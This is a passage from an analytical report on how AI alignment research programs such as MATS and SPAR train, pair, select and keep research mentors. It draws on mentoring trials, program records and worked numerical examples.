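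A program can later use a survey from CIMER to check whether the mentor and mentee still agree. The survey lists about 40 things a mentor might do, such as giving useful feedback or helping to manage data. Both people mark which of these the mentor does, and the mentee also rates how important each one is. In a sample result, the pair agrees on 33 of 40 items, but five of those are things that both say the mentor does not do. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the mentoring is good, and CIMER advises staff to look first for important unmet needs.

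### Conduct and research judgment

The course teaches mentors how to conduct the relationship, but not how to judge which research is worth doing. It would not help this mentor decide whether a text-only classifier is the right comparison, whether five points is a sensible threshold, or whether the backup project is any better. If the mentor gets these wrong, the pair will follow their schedule and abandon a good project.

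The first session of *Entering Mentoring* comes closest to covering research judgment, because it discusses what makes a good research project. Earlier groups of mentors said a project should be feasible, have a reasonable scope, produce data the student can present, and become difficult only after the student has gained some confidence. A study of how a chatbot's politeness varies with question length could meet all of these criteria without contributing to AI safety.

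This gap mattered less for the mentors in the randomized trial. They had 15 years of mentoring experience on average, and 88% were full or associate professors, so most had been choosing research questions for a long time. The trial tested a course in mentoring conduct on people who already had research judgment. A new alignment mentor may need to learn research judgment as well as conduct.

Better conduct can still improve a mentor's research decisions, because a mentor who reacts calmly to failed runs will hear about more of them. The mentor must also be able to interpret those failures. In Perez's jailbreaking project, for example, a good relationship might have encouraged a mentee to admit that the first plot showed no pattern, but someone still had to think of plotting the data differently.

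Some advice on how mentors should behave could even hinder mentoring. *Transforming Emergency Medicine Mentorship* (Reznick and Steckler, 2026) describes three one-hour workshops that train mentors to act less like expert advisors and more like curious, non-judgmental thinking partners. That may suit a senior doctor helping a colleague think about their career, but a beginner with eight weeks left may need an expert to tell them that their project isn't working.

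### Newer mentors and shorter courses

An earlier, non-randomized study tested the course on people more like new alignment mentors. In *The Merits of Training Mentors*, Pfund and colleagues (2006) surveyed 85 mentors, mainly graduate students and postdocs, and 84 undergraduates in research programs at Wisconsin. Some cohorts of mentors had to take the course and others were not offered it, so the keenest mentors could not opt in.

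Trained mentors were more likely to discuss expectations with their students and to talk about mentoring with their own advisors. Their students were also more likely to agree that the mentor had regularly assessed what they were learning. But overall, the survey responses of students with trained and untrained mentors did not differ significantly. The researchers think this was partly because students had good experiences with untrained mentors too. MATS could have the same difficulty if it used satisfaction ratings to test a mentor training course, since its mentees already gave their mentors 8.1 out of 10.

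A shorter course may work about as well, at least according to the mentors who take it. *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence training academy* (Weber-Main, Shanedling and colleagues, 2019) assigned 59 faculty members to either a 90-minute online module followed by five hours of workshops or a two-page tip sheet. Of these, 42% had only one to five years of mentoring experience. Three months later, the trained group's average rating of its own skills had risen by 0.85 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.17 in the tip-sheet group. By then, 72% of the trained group had changed something about their mentoring, compared with 29% of the tip-sheet group.

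The online module produced most of the gain in self-rated knowledge, raising the average by 1.34 points, and the workshops added another 0.35. The tip-sheet group gained 0.51, either from reading two pages or from answering the same questions twice. Only 42% of the trained group planned to change their mentoring after the module alone, but everyone who answered after the workshops did. Participants also valued the workshops more than the module. The module is free for anyone to use, so it could suit a remote program like SPAR. However, these results are all self-reports from mentors, and Weber-Main and colleagues did not survey any mentees.

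It is also unclear how long the benefits last. In another randomized trial, mentor training may have improved how well mentors met the psychological needs of scholars from underrepresented groups, but the effect did not persist.

None of these trials measured what the mentees went on to produce, but evaluations of programs that train researchers directly have. *Strengthening the clinical academic pathway*, a review of programs for doctors and dentists, found 14 studies that counted publications, nine of which reported a significant increase. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* used public records of papers and grants to compare 55 people whom a program had accepted with 47 whom it had rejected. The program presumably chose the stronger applicants, so the comparison can make it look more effective than it is. Researchers could avoid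 this problem by randomizing mentors to a course and then looking up their mentees' papers.

Such a trial would need many mentors. If MATS assigned 50 mentors to a course and 50 to a control group, and scored one mentee per mentor, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, the size of the penalty for first-year mathematics teachers in California, it would need about 1,600 mentors in each group. Even several programs together could therefore detect only fairly large effects on mentees' research.

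Researchers also know little about which parts of a course matter most, so a program that shortens the course has to guess what it can safely leave out. This gap in knowledge led Mosconi, Sosnoff and colleagues (2026) to review the research on mentor training in clinical and translational research.

### Training in alignment programs

MATS does not appear to have published a handbook, onboarding course or workshop for its mentors, or an evaluation of one. Its Winter 2023–24 retrospective lists training, along with funding, housing and office space, among the support it provides to make it easier for mentors to take on mentees, but this probably means training for the mentees. MATS research managers give mentors some feedback, for instance by passing on mentees' requests. This may help mentors improve, but MATS has not reported whether it does.

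On an older page for prospective mentors, SPAR offers to promote their projects, manage applications and handle most of the administration, but does not mention training. The page also lists deadlines for mid-project and final feedback reports, but it is unclear whether these are about the mentor, the mentee or the project. Both programs may do more in private, and smaller programs may train their mentors without advertising it.

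An alignment program could build on an existing course. *Scaling evidence-based interventions* (Spencer, McDaniels and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Entering Mentoring* exists in more than 15 versions and that the materials are free. *Mentoring up for early career investigators* (Sancheznieto, Asquith and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot of a related course for researchers who are mentees and mentors at the same time, as some recent alignment mentees are.

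An institution needs more than someone who can teach the course. Spencer and colleagues surveyed people who had attended a workshop on how to lead the course, and 73% of those who replied had since led it. Only 30% replied, so the true share may well be lower. Those who had led the course were more likely than the rest to have had protected time, administrative help and support from their institution's leaders.

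The eight-hour course is also long for such short programs. SPAR's older page lists a minimum of one hour a week, or about 13 hours over a three-month project, so the training would add about 60% to a mentor's time. SPAR now requires two hours a week, so the training would add almost a third. At MATS, eight hours is two thirds of the minimum meeting time with a mentee over 12 weeks. A program with only two hours for training could cover expectations before the mentees arrive. That topic has the best support in the randomized trial, although the trial did not test it separately.

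## Program reports: pairing new mentors with experienced ones

Mentor training courses teach people how to treat a mentee, but teach little about which research is worth doing. A new mentor could learn that by sharing a project with an experienced mentor, who sees the same results each week and can explain which ones deserve a follow-up and why. Several alignment programs allow co-mentoring, but none appears to have published a comparison between mentees with one mentor and mentees with two.

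### The megastream

The best-documented case is the "megastream" at MATS in Summer 2026, which brought together mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned) and other organizations.

Fellows send MATS one application for the whole stream that opens with Anthropic's pitch session, and they can name the mentors they would most like to work with. They can also pitch their own projects at the session. After about a week of trials, they submit their preferences, and in week two they join a project with whoever pitched it as the primary mentor.

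Each team meets its mentors weekly, and some teams also meet daily without them. Some co-mentors come to meetings only as needed, while others do as much as the primary mentor.

MATS presents the megastream as a way to share infrastructure and simplify the program for fellows, and does not describe it as a way to train mentors. A new mentor would have people to learn from, since MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* page lists 13 mentors, six of whom lead a team or a research area. But co-mentors join projects voluntarily, and no rule pairs new mentors with experienced ones, so two new mentors or two team leads could end up sharing a project.

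A new mentor could still learn something from each step. At the pitch session, they can compare their proposal with dozens of others, and a week later they find out whether any fellow wants to work on it. This is quick feedback on the idea, although fellows may just prefer a famous mentor. The week of trials may also expose a flaw in the project before anyone commits to it.

After that, the megastream offers less help. A new mentor who joins a senior colleague's project can watch the colleague make decisions without having to make them. One who pitches a project immediately becomes its primary mentor and is responsible for every decision, with an experienced co-mentor only if one happens to be interested. To train mentors deliberately, MATS could reserve a co-mentor's place for a beginner on some projects and ask the two mentors to discuss the supervision with each other.

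The design has lasted beyond one cohort. MATS's *Anthropic* page describes a later stream of 11 mentors, all from Anthropic, with the same pitches, trials and optional co-mentors.

### Other ways to share supervision

Alex Cloud and Alex Turner, who run a MATS stream called Team Shard, come closer to an apprenticeship, because Cloud was Turner's mentee one cohort before becoming his co-mentor. But according to MATS's *Team Shard* page, Cloud has a doctorate in statistics and did applied research at Riot Games and Amazon before he moved into alignment. His quick promotion is therefore weak evidence that someone who has done only one research project could do the same.

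Turner and Cloud's arrangement also shows how much time pairing can take. *Team Shard*, their call for Summer 2026 applicants, promised each mentee two weekly meetings of about 45 minutes, one with each mentor. With four mentees, each mentor would spend about three hours a week in meetings. Turner would have spent the same time without Cloud, so pairing would double the mentees' meeting time without saving Turner any.

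Joint meetings take less time. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (Kane, 2026) describes weekly meetings on Team Shard from January to March 2026, in which Kane and a teammate had just under an hour to present their experiments and plan the next week. If both mentors attend such meetings with two pairs of mentees, each mentor spends less than two hours a week in them. A new co-mentor also hears how the experienced one reacts to the same results, which doesn't happen when they meet mentees separately.

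Kane's team spent about five of the twelve weeks on small exploratory experiments before it settled on a project. He had the impression that most MATS teams took two weeks at most. Thursday, he writes, was "where experiments went to die and then be reborn again". A new mentor would see many more ideas rejected in five weeks of this than in the megastream's one week of trials, and would hear why. The drawback for mentees is that they have only about seven weeks left for the project they choose.

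Other former mentees may work alongside their old mentors, but public records rarely show it. Anthropic lists Nina Panickssery as a potential mentor for its fellowship, along with Ethan Perez and other senior researchers, but does not say whether she shares projects with Evan Hubinger, who mentored her at MATS.

At the Alignment Research Center, most mentees work on several projects and some have several mentors. According to MATS, a typical mentee there spends about a quarter of their time, or about ten hours of a 40-hour week, collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. That is several times as long as they get with their official mentor. These mentees see more than one style of supervision before they supervise anyone. But a new mentor there may still work alone if a colleague takes over only when the mentee changes projects.

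SPAR lets mentors run a project together, and neither has to be experienced. This may be most useful to people with little time. SPAR generally expects a weekly team meeting plus a meeting with each mentee every week or two. With four mentees, a one-hour team meeting and weekly half-hour individual meetings take three hours a week, which is more than SPAR's two-hour minimum. Two mentors could each spend two hours by running the team meeting together and meeting with two mentees each.

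Arthur Conmy interviews people from Neel Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda does not take on, rather than sharing projects with another mentor. This lets him choose among people who have already done some research under observation. New mentors might benefit from this even more than Conmy does, because they have little practice at selecting mentees. However, it doesn't help them once the project starts.

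### Evidence from university laboratories

In many university laboratories, a professor mentors postdocs, postdocs mentor senior doctoral students, and senior students mentor newer ones. Researchers call this cascading mentorship.

Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*, followed 336 doctoral students who started in the biological sciences at 53 US universities in 2014. Each year, the students submitted a piece of research writing that nobody else had edited, and two blind raters scored it on 12 skills, such as experimental design and basing conclusions on results. In their second year, the students also reported who took part in which activities in their laboratory. Three of the reported activities predicted better results, one of them on two measures:

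| Activity in the laboratory | Student's result | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs join discussions | Steady growth over four years | 4.20 (1.59 to 11.10) |
| Postdocs join discussions | Good progress from year 3 to 4 | 5.14 (1.69 to 15.60) |
| Senior students join discussions | Good progress from year 3 to 4 | 4.50 (1.39 to 14.58) |
| Senior students use the research literature | Good progress from year 2 to 3 | 3.85 (1.07 to 13.89) |

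"Good progress" means the student moved into a higher skill group or stayed in the highest one. Having postdocs in the laboratory predicted better results only if they joined the discussions, and nothing the professors did was a significant predictor.

These effects are probably smaller than they look. Feldon and colleagues write that students were over four times as likely to improve when postdocs joined discussions, but their figure of 4.2 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 25% of students would grow steadily without the postdocs, that odds ratio implies 58% with them, or a little over twice as many. The fourth-year results are fragile. Only 7% of students made good progress that year, about 21 of the 297 in the final sample, and Feldon and colleagues tested 78 possible predictors. They corrected for the number of tests, but 57% of the skill scores were missing by then.

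The causes are also uncertain. Laboratories where postdocs talk to students may be better in other ways, perhaps because of the professor. If nearly every professor joined the discussions, the study could hardly have detected a benefit from their taking part.

The study supports giving alignment mentees regular contact with someone closer to their own level than a senior mentor. The result for senior doctoral students is the most relevant because, like many recent alignment mentees, they had no doctorate yet. In interviews with 82 of the students, 18 described hands-on instruction from postdocs and 17 described feedback. A junior co-mentor could provide both. But the researchers did not compare students with one supervisor to students with two. They also did not measure whether the postdocs became better mentors, and improving new mentors is the main reason to pair them with experienced ones.

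Advice for undergraduate programs suggests that the professor should stay involved. *Ten simple rules for running a summer research program* reports that undergraduates benefit more when the student, a senior trainee and a professor all deal directly with one another. *Students as ecologists* recommends sharing supervision with a postdoc or graduate student who works on a similar project, as long as the professor checks in regularly.

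### A division of labor for one project

In the earlier example, a recent mentee supervises a 12-week probe project and has agreed to switch in week 4 unless the probe beats a text-only classifier by at least five percentage points. An experienced co-mentor could help judge whether this test is sensible. The two mentors might divide the work as follows, although no program has tested this schedule.

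| Weeks | New mentor | Experienced mentor | Hours a week (new, experienced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the plan and chooses a backup project | Approves both and meets the mentee | 4, 2 |
| 2–4 | Leads the weekly meeting and sets daily priorities | Attends every meeting and decides in week 4 whether to continue | 3, 1.5 |
| 5–8 | Becomes primary mentor and decides on the direction | Attends every other meeting and can veto a major change | 3, 1 |
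| 9–12 | Decides which experiments to finish and what the paper claims | Comments on the draft and answers questions | 3, 0.5 |

From week 2, the experienced mentor's hours include a weekly half-hour alone with the new mentor. Before each meeting, the new mentor writes down what they would do next and why. The experienced mentor gives an opinion only after reading this, so both can see where their judgments differ.

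Suppose in week 4 the probe correctly classifies about 81% of 400 test answers and the text classifier about 78%. The new mentor recommends switching because the three-point gap is below the five-point threshold. The experienced mentor replies that with only 400 answers, chance could easily move the gap by two or three points, and suggests testing both on another 2,000 answers before deciding. The new mentor learns to check how uncertain a result is before applying a rule to it, and the mentee may keep a good project.

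If the new mentor's written recommendations are still poor by week 5, the experienced mentor can delay the handover and keep the final say. Either way, the mentee should know who is in charge each week.

### What can go wrong

Two mentors who see a mentee separately may give conflicting advice. One might ask for a larger dataset and the other, days later, for a different model, and the mentee then tries to do both or follows the more famous mentor. The megastream's rule that the primary mentor decides should settle most of these conflicts. Joint meetings can prevent some of them, and a beginner may learn a lot from hearing two researchers disagree and work out who is right. If the mentee is reluctant to complain, a research manager can step in, since MATS's research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week.

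Tasks can also be missed because each mentor assumes that the other has checked the data or read the draft, especially if one attends "as needed" and nobody has agreed who decides when that is. The mentors could list these tasks in week 1 and assign each to one person. The list should include the mentee's reference, which Kane considers more valuable to a newcomer than time spent on job applications during the program. The new mentor usually knows the mentee's work better, but the experienced mentor can compare the mentee with others and is more likely to be known to employers, so they could write the reference together.

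A mentee may also join a project because of a senior mentor's name and then see little of that person. Kane found that mentors were often unavailable by default but had some free time for questions between weekly meetings. Mentees sometimes make this worse. In a comment on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, one of Perez's fellows wrote that his collaborators routinely booked too few meetings with him.

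Programs could publish the hours each mentor expects to spend, but they would have to keep the figures up to date. MATS has advertised more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week with Team Shard. Turner and Cloud's call for applicants lists about an hour and a half. Turner's own page lists 45 minutes plus occasional meetings with Cloud, so applicants can't tell how much time they would get with the less experienced mentor.

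An experienced mentor can also be too involved. If the mentee takes every difficult question to the experienced mentor, the new mentor becomes an assistant and finishes the program without having made an important decision. From week 5, the experienced mentor could pass these questions to the new mentor, except when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Even when none of this goes wrong, pairing saves experienced mentors little time at first. In the schedule above, the experienced mentor spends 12.5 hours on the project and the new mentor spends 37. An experienced mentor working alone at two hours a week would spend 24 hours, so pairing saves them almost half their time but doubles the total mentoring time. If they would otherwise have offered only MATS's minimum of one hour a week, they save nothing.

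The larger saving comes later, if the new mentor goes on to supervise two more projects alone. The same 12.5 hours will then have helped three projects, instead of covering about half of one. This is a gain only if the new mentor needed the help. An established researcher who is new to supervising might have done well alone, and the program could then have given those hours to someone with a shorter research record.

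## Program reports: selecting mentors and widening the pool

Before a program can train new mentors or pair them with experienced ones, it has to decide whom to accept. MATS rejects at least half of the people who apply to mentor and limits how many mentees each accepted mentor gets. SPAR, by contrast, sets a minimum level of research experience and leaves much of the rest to the mentors and their applicants.

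### Two selection policies

MATS's leadership itself reviewed every offer to mentor for Winter 2023–24. According to Rocket and colleagues, it asked how much the person's research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts thought of the person and the agenda, and whether the agenda might open up a new approach to the problem. It also considered the person's research and mentoring experience, what they would do without MATS's support, and how supporting them would shape the wider field. Mentoring experience shared one of these six criteria with research experience, so a researcher who had never supervised anyone could still do very well.

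Considering what people would do without the program's support can count against experienced supervisors. MATS saw less reason to support someone who already found enough students through a university, as most professors do.

For Winter 2024–25, MATS recruited 12 advisors for its planned advisory board from a list of about 100 candidates. The advisors rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10 and suggested how many mentees each should have. The median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted people who averaged 7 or more, plus some between 5 and 7 who made the research more varied. It also drew on its own records and the advisors' knowledge to assess how well applicants mentored. These sources can't contain much about the mentoring of someone who has never supervised. MATS may know how a former mentee performed, but that mostly shows how well they do research under someone else's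 direction.

One commenter objected that a breakdown of the advisors by field didn't let outsiders judge the process, and MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisors. They include Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Marius Hobbhahn, who was once a MATS mentee. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any rating they gave themselves.

MATS may have turned down some good mentors because they worked in a crowded field. It accepted 11 of 18 applicants who worked on overseeing and controlling AI systems, but only 7 of 24 who worked on interpretability. After the previous winter, it had decided to reduce the share of interpretability research. Other programs could approach the 17 interpretability applicants it rejected.

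By September 2026, MATS was hiring someone to run its three or four rounds of mentor selection each year. *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) describes a job close to grantmaking. The manager seeks out mentors, collects ratings from a committee and advisors, and proposes how many mentees each mentor should have. The manager also judges returning mentors by their mentees' ratings, their mentees' research and careers, and how engaged the mentors were. This is much better evidence of how well someone supervises than what MATS's leadership listed in 2023–24, but it exists only for people who have already mentored.

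SPAR requires less of prospective mentors. For Spring 2025, it invited graduate students, faculty, industry professionals, and full-time or independent researchers with a strong background in AI safety, and it accepted undergraduates only in exceptional cases. Its Fall 2025 call said that mentors needed no previous mentoring experience and that new ones would receive guidance. For Spring 2026, SPAR kept the exception for undergraduates. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars had to propose projects close to existing research, while senior graduate students, postdocs and professionals at a lab could propose any project within SPAR's areas. SPAR also accepted biosecurity projects for the first time that round, and it offered about 50% more projects than in the previous one.

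SPAR's applicants then choose which projects to apply to. They can see a mentor's topic and reputation, but usually not how well the mentor supervises. SPAR notes that famous mentors and organizations tend to attract more applicants, so an unknown first-time mentor may have only a few applicants to choose from. SPAR tries to correct this by labeling projects that have received fewer applications.

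MATS also considers applicants' preferences when it matches them with mentors, but it first decides how many mentees each mentor can have. SPAR tells mentors they can accept as many people as they are excited about, so a popular but untested mentor can take six. SPAR requires regular written reports from mentees, so its staff may notice when a project is in trouble, but by then the mentees have lost some of their three months.

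### Whether selection has become stricter

In 2023, a MATS organizer said the program had supported all but about two of the people who had offered to mentor. MATS had 15 mentors that summer, so if everyone it supported took part, it accepted about 88% of those who offered. Later acceptance rates were lower, at 44% for Winter 2024–25, about half for Summer 2025, and 27% for Winter 2026.

These rates do not prove that the standard rose. If 20 strong and 20 weak researchers apply and a program takes the strong ones, it accepts half. If the same 20 strong researchers apply the next year with 60 weak ones, the program accepts a quarter by the same standard.

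MATS's standard also depends on how many places it has to fill. It set the cut-offs of 5 and 7 partly to reach 80 mentees for Winter 2024–25. When some mentors took fewer mentees than MATS had offered them, it added mentors from its waiting list but still ended up with 77 mentees. It also accepted one person who expressed interest after the list was supposed to be final, because that person was very prominent in the field.

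MATS may have become less selective about mentors again in Summer 2026. If applications to mentor kept growing 2.2-fold a year, about 250 people applied for that cohort. The 100 mentors announced in MATS's *Summer 2026* would then be about 40% of applicants, well above the previous winter's rate.

### How many mentees to give a new mentor

MATS can't know in advance how well first-time mentors will supervise, so it protects itself mainly by giving them few mentees. In Winter 2023–24, when money was short, it gave each place to the mentor for whom one more mentee seemed most valuable. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS might give an experienced mentor four mentees before a less experienced mentor got any, but might also give a new mentor one mentee before an experienced mentor got an eighth.

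An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. An experienced mentor's first mentee adds 10 units of value, and each further mentee adds one unit less than the one before because the mentor has less time for them. A new mentor is equally likely to be good or poor. If they are good, their first mentee adds 8 units, the second 7, and so on. If they are poor, their first mentee adds 1 unit and any others add nothing.

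The program expects the new mentor's first mentee to add 4.5 units, the average of 8 and 1. The experienced mentor's sixth mentee adds 5 and the seventh adds 4. With seven places, the program should therefore give six to the experienced mentor and one to the new mentor.

With only six places, giving all of them to the experienced mentor produces a total of 45. Giving the sixth place to the new mentor lowers the expected total to 44.5, but the program learns something about the new mentor that it can use in the next cohort. If it learns that the new mentor is good, it can give the experienced mentor four mentees and the new one two, for a total of 49. If it learns that the new mentor is poor, it can give all six places to the experienced mentor again, for a total of 45. On average, the trial lowers the current cohort's total by half a unit and raises the next cohort's by two.

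However, one mentee's results are weak evidence about the mentor, since a strong mentee may succeed despite poor supervision. The new mentor also may not come back. The table shows how much these two problems matter, counting only the gain in the next cohort.

| How often the program judges the new mentor correctly | Average gain if the mentor returns | Chance of returning at which the trial breaks even |
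|---|---|---|
| Always | 2.0 | 25% |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 | 63% |
| 70% of the time | 0.45 | Cannot break even in one cohort |

MATS's lists of mentors suggest that many don't return immediately. Only six of the 15 mentors (40%) from Summer 2023 mentored again that winter. Of the five who had been new in the summer, only Jeffrey Ladish did. If a new mentor has a 40% chance of returning, the trial in the example is worthwhile by the next cohort only if the program judges the mentor correctly about nine times out of ten. The trial is more worthwhile if mentors return later or for several cohorts. Vanessa Kosoy, for example, was not on the Summer 2023 list but returned that winter.

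Judging a new mentor that accurately would be difficult. A program would have to estimate how well a mentee would have done under someone else, and it could learn little about that from applications. In an analysis of its selection data, MATS (2026) found that application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their mentees, depending on the cohort. The analysis is unsigned and reads like an internal working document, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

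A program could get more evidence by starting the new mentor with two mentees, but in the example it would give up 3 units instead of 0.5. It would give up less by learning more from a single mentee, for instance by asking a research manager who sees the mentor and mentee every week. The example also leaves out that new mentors improve with practice, which is a reason to try them even when the program learns little about them.

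MATS now includes "value of information" among the factors its new manager should weigh when allocating mentees. That factor can apply to an unproven research agenda as well as an unproven mentor. SPAR could limit first-time mentors to one or two mentees without otherwise changing how it selects mentors.

### Keeping past mentors

If all 15 of the Summer 2023 mentors had stayed, MATS would have needed seven new mentors that winter instead of 16, and they would have made up 30% of the cohort rather than 70%. Keeping mentors is therefore one of the few ways to make the pool both larger and more experienced.

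MATS was turning away very few people in 2023, so most of the nine who didn't return probably chose not to. Some may have supervised elsewhere, such as at Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley that was running the Astra Fellowship and a program for visiting researchers that winter. When a mentor moves between programs, the staff of each program have to learn about the mentor from scratch unless they can see the other programs' records.

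Losing time for their own research probably discourages others. In Rocket and colleagues' survey, 95% of mentors would have had less time for their own projects if they had taken another mentee. For 74%, mentoring overall took time from projects they were also pursuing outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of that time on projects they couldn't pursue at all during the program.

Whether this is worth the mentor's time depends on how useful the mentee's work is to them. A full-time mentee works about 480 hours over 12 weeks. If the mentor spends two hours a week with them, or 24 hours in total, the mentor's research benefits as long as an hour of the mentee's work is worth more than three minutes of the mentor's own. That seems achievable if the mentee works on the mentor's agenda, but much less so if the mentee chooses an unrelated topic or needs far more help.

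### Lowering the cost of mentoring

Programs have tried to reduce the time mentoring takes, with modest results. The median mentor in Winter 2023–24 estimated that research managers had saved them four productive hours and valued this help at $3,000. Four hours is less than half the time they would have needed to mentor one more person, which was at least an hour a week for ten weeks.

Choosing mentees also takes mentors' time, and programs can take over more of that work. One mentor that winter scored applicants in a spreadsheet to avoid favoring people they knew, and reported that this took a lot of time without much benefit. Each MATS stream used to review its own applicants, but MATS centralized part of this work for the winter 2026 cohort and found no visible change in how highly mentors rated their mentees. Mentors may therefore have saved time without getting weaker mentees, although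 the analysis doesn't measure how many hours they saved.

Some screening tests may also be unnecessary. In three cohorts, applicants with higher scores on a general programming test were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, the scores did not predict mentors' ratings. This is partly expected, because applicants with low scores got in only if they were strong in some other way. Still, the result suggests that mentors gain little by comparing the programming scores of two applicants who are both good enough.

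### Part-time programs as a first step

A part-time program lets people try supervising before they commit to a full-time mentee. For Spring 2025, SPAR invited more junior mentors to "try their fit for leading research". They can start at two hours a week and withdraw before the project begins if no applicant seems suitable.

SPAR's low commitment also means that mentees do less work. Someone who works ten hours a week contributes 120 hours over 12 weeks. If the mentor still spends 24 hours, an hour of the mentee's time must be worth a fifth of an hour of the mentor's for the research to benefit, rather than a twentieth. Larger teams that share meetings improve this ratio, but they are harder for a beginner to supervise. New mentors should probably think of SPAR mainly as practice.

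Other programs could learn from that practice, since a SPAR round produces evidence about supervision that MATS lacks for most new mentor applicants. Many SPAR mentees are beginners with little time, so slow progress may have little to do with the mentor. But SPAR could ask mentees a few specific questions, such as whether the mentor noticed problems early and gave clear feedback, and share the answers with MATS if the mentor agrees.

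### Recruiting from outside the field

Unlike last year's mentees, many professors and senior engineers have supervised people for years but don't know which alignment questions are worth three months of work. The doctoral studies suggest that established researchers can supervise well even the first time, but the researchers in those studies were working in their own fields.

One solution is to have someone other than the mentor supply the knowledge of alignment. A student group at Georgia Tech has tried this, with faculty as mentors and experienced student organizers as research managers. The organizers found the arrangement promising but thought it was too soon to tell whether it worked. The arrangement also depends on finding interested professors, and the group had earlier found none.

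Senior researchers could also become mentees before they mentor. In 2023, about 10% of MATS's mentees were postdocs, and MATS wanted that share to rise. It was relying on the rest of the AI safety community to reach senior researchers and doubted that the community was doing so. A postdoc who has already supervised students could spend 12 weeks learning the field, then mentor in a later cohort with much less risk than someone who has just finished a bachelor's degree. This takes longer than inviting the postdoc to mentor immediately, but it lets the program see their judgment on an alignment problem before giving them mentees.

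MATS now plans to seek out more mentors directly, which suggests that open applications don't bring in everyone it wants. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research among the contacts for its new manager, but other programs also look for mentors there. Recruiting one of their researchers adds to the field's supply of mentors only if that person would not otherwise have supervised anyone.

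### The objection to rapid growth

Some people in AI safety think programs should not try to grow this quickly. An influential 2022 memo argued that "mass movement building" would dilute the quality of the field. In a 2023 reply, MATS summarized three criticisms of programs that grow too rapidly: they may train more researchers than there are jobs, encourage people who end up making AI systems more capable rather than safer, and bring in too many people with naive or overly deferential views.

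The concern about deference applies especially to recent mentees who become mentors. Someone who has worked on one agenda under one supervisor may pass on that supervisor's assumptions without examining them. Their mentees can then produce competent work that only extends the original supervisor's. SPAR's rule that junior mentors stay close to their existing research makes bad supervision less likely but derivative projects more likely. MATS's preference for varied agendas works against derivative projects, though only among the mentors it selects.

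MATS called the concerns "real and important" and pointed out that some alumni projects were attracting funding and hiring people. In a later comment, it wrote that it had been trying since 2022 to expand research "as much as is prudent" given the available mentors and talent. It accepted that rapid growth is risky and that slower, more careful work would be sensible if advanced AI were further away. It also described support staff who supplement mentors and a curriculum meant to teach mentees to question the reasoning behind a project.

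In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that he did not really understand the concern about dilution. If growth attracts weaker people, he argued, programs and funders can keep high standards, forums can moderate more strictly, and funders can slow growth as a last resort. He added that growth need not lower the average quality of people in the field, since most smart people don't yet work on AI safety. He also noted that leading AI companies had grown two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

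High standards are a good answer to the worry that weak applicants will flood the field, but a weaker one when the people applying them are new. Mentors choose their mentees and recommend them for extensions, so if mentors' judgment gets worse, so does the selection of mentees. The comparison with companies doesn't help much either, because a company can suffer from dilution without being concerned about it. Companies also have customers who complain when products get worse, whereas a derivative safety paper may not visibly harm anyone.

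The critics have little evidence that quality has fallen. According to MATS, mentors' average ratings of their mentees stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The share of mentees with high ratings showed no clear trend. These figures fit neither the steady decline that a critic described nor the consistent improvement that MATS claimed in response.

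Stable ratings could still hide a decline, because the mentors changed between cohorts and a mentor who doesn't recognize derivative work will rate it highly. A separate set of reviews agreed only weakly with the mentors' ratings, and the agreement fell over time, although different reviewers or projects could explain that. MATS could test for this more directly by asking a few experienced researchers to read a random sample of final papers from every cohort, with names and dates removed, and rate how sound and original each one is. They would have to judge originality by what was known when the paper was written, because an early paper may look obvious once others have built on it.
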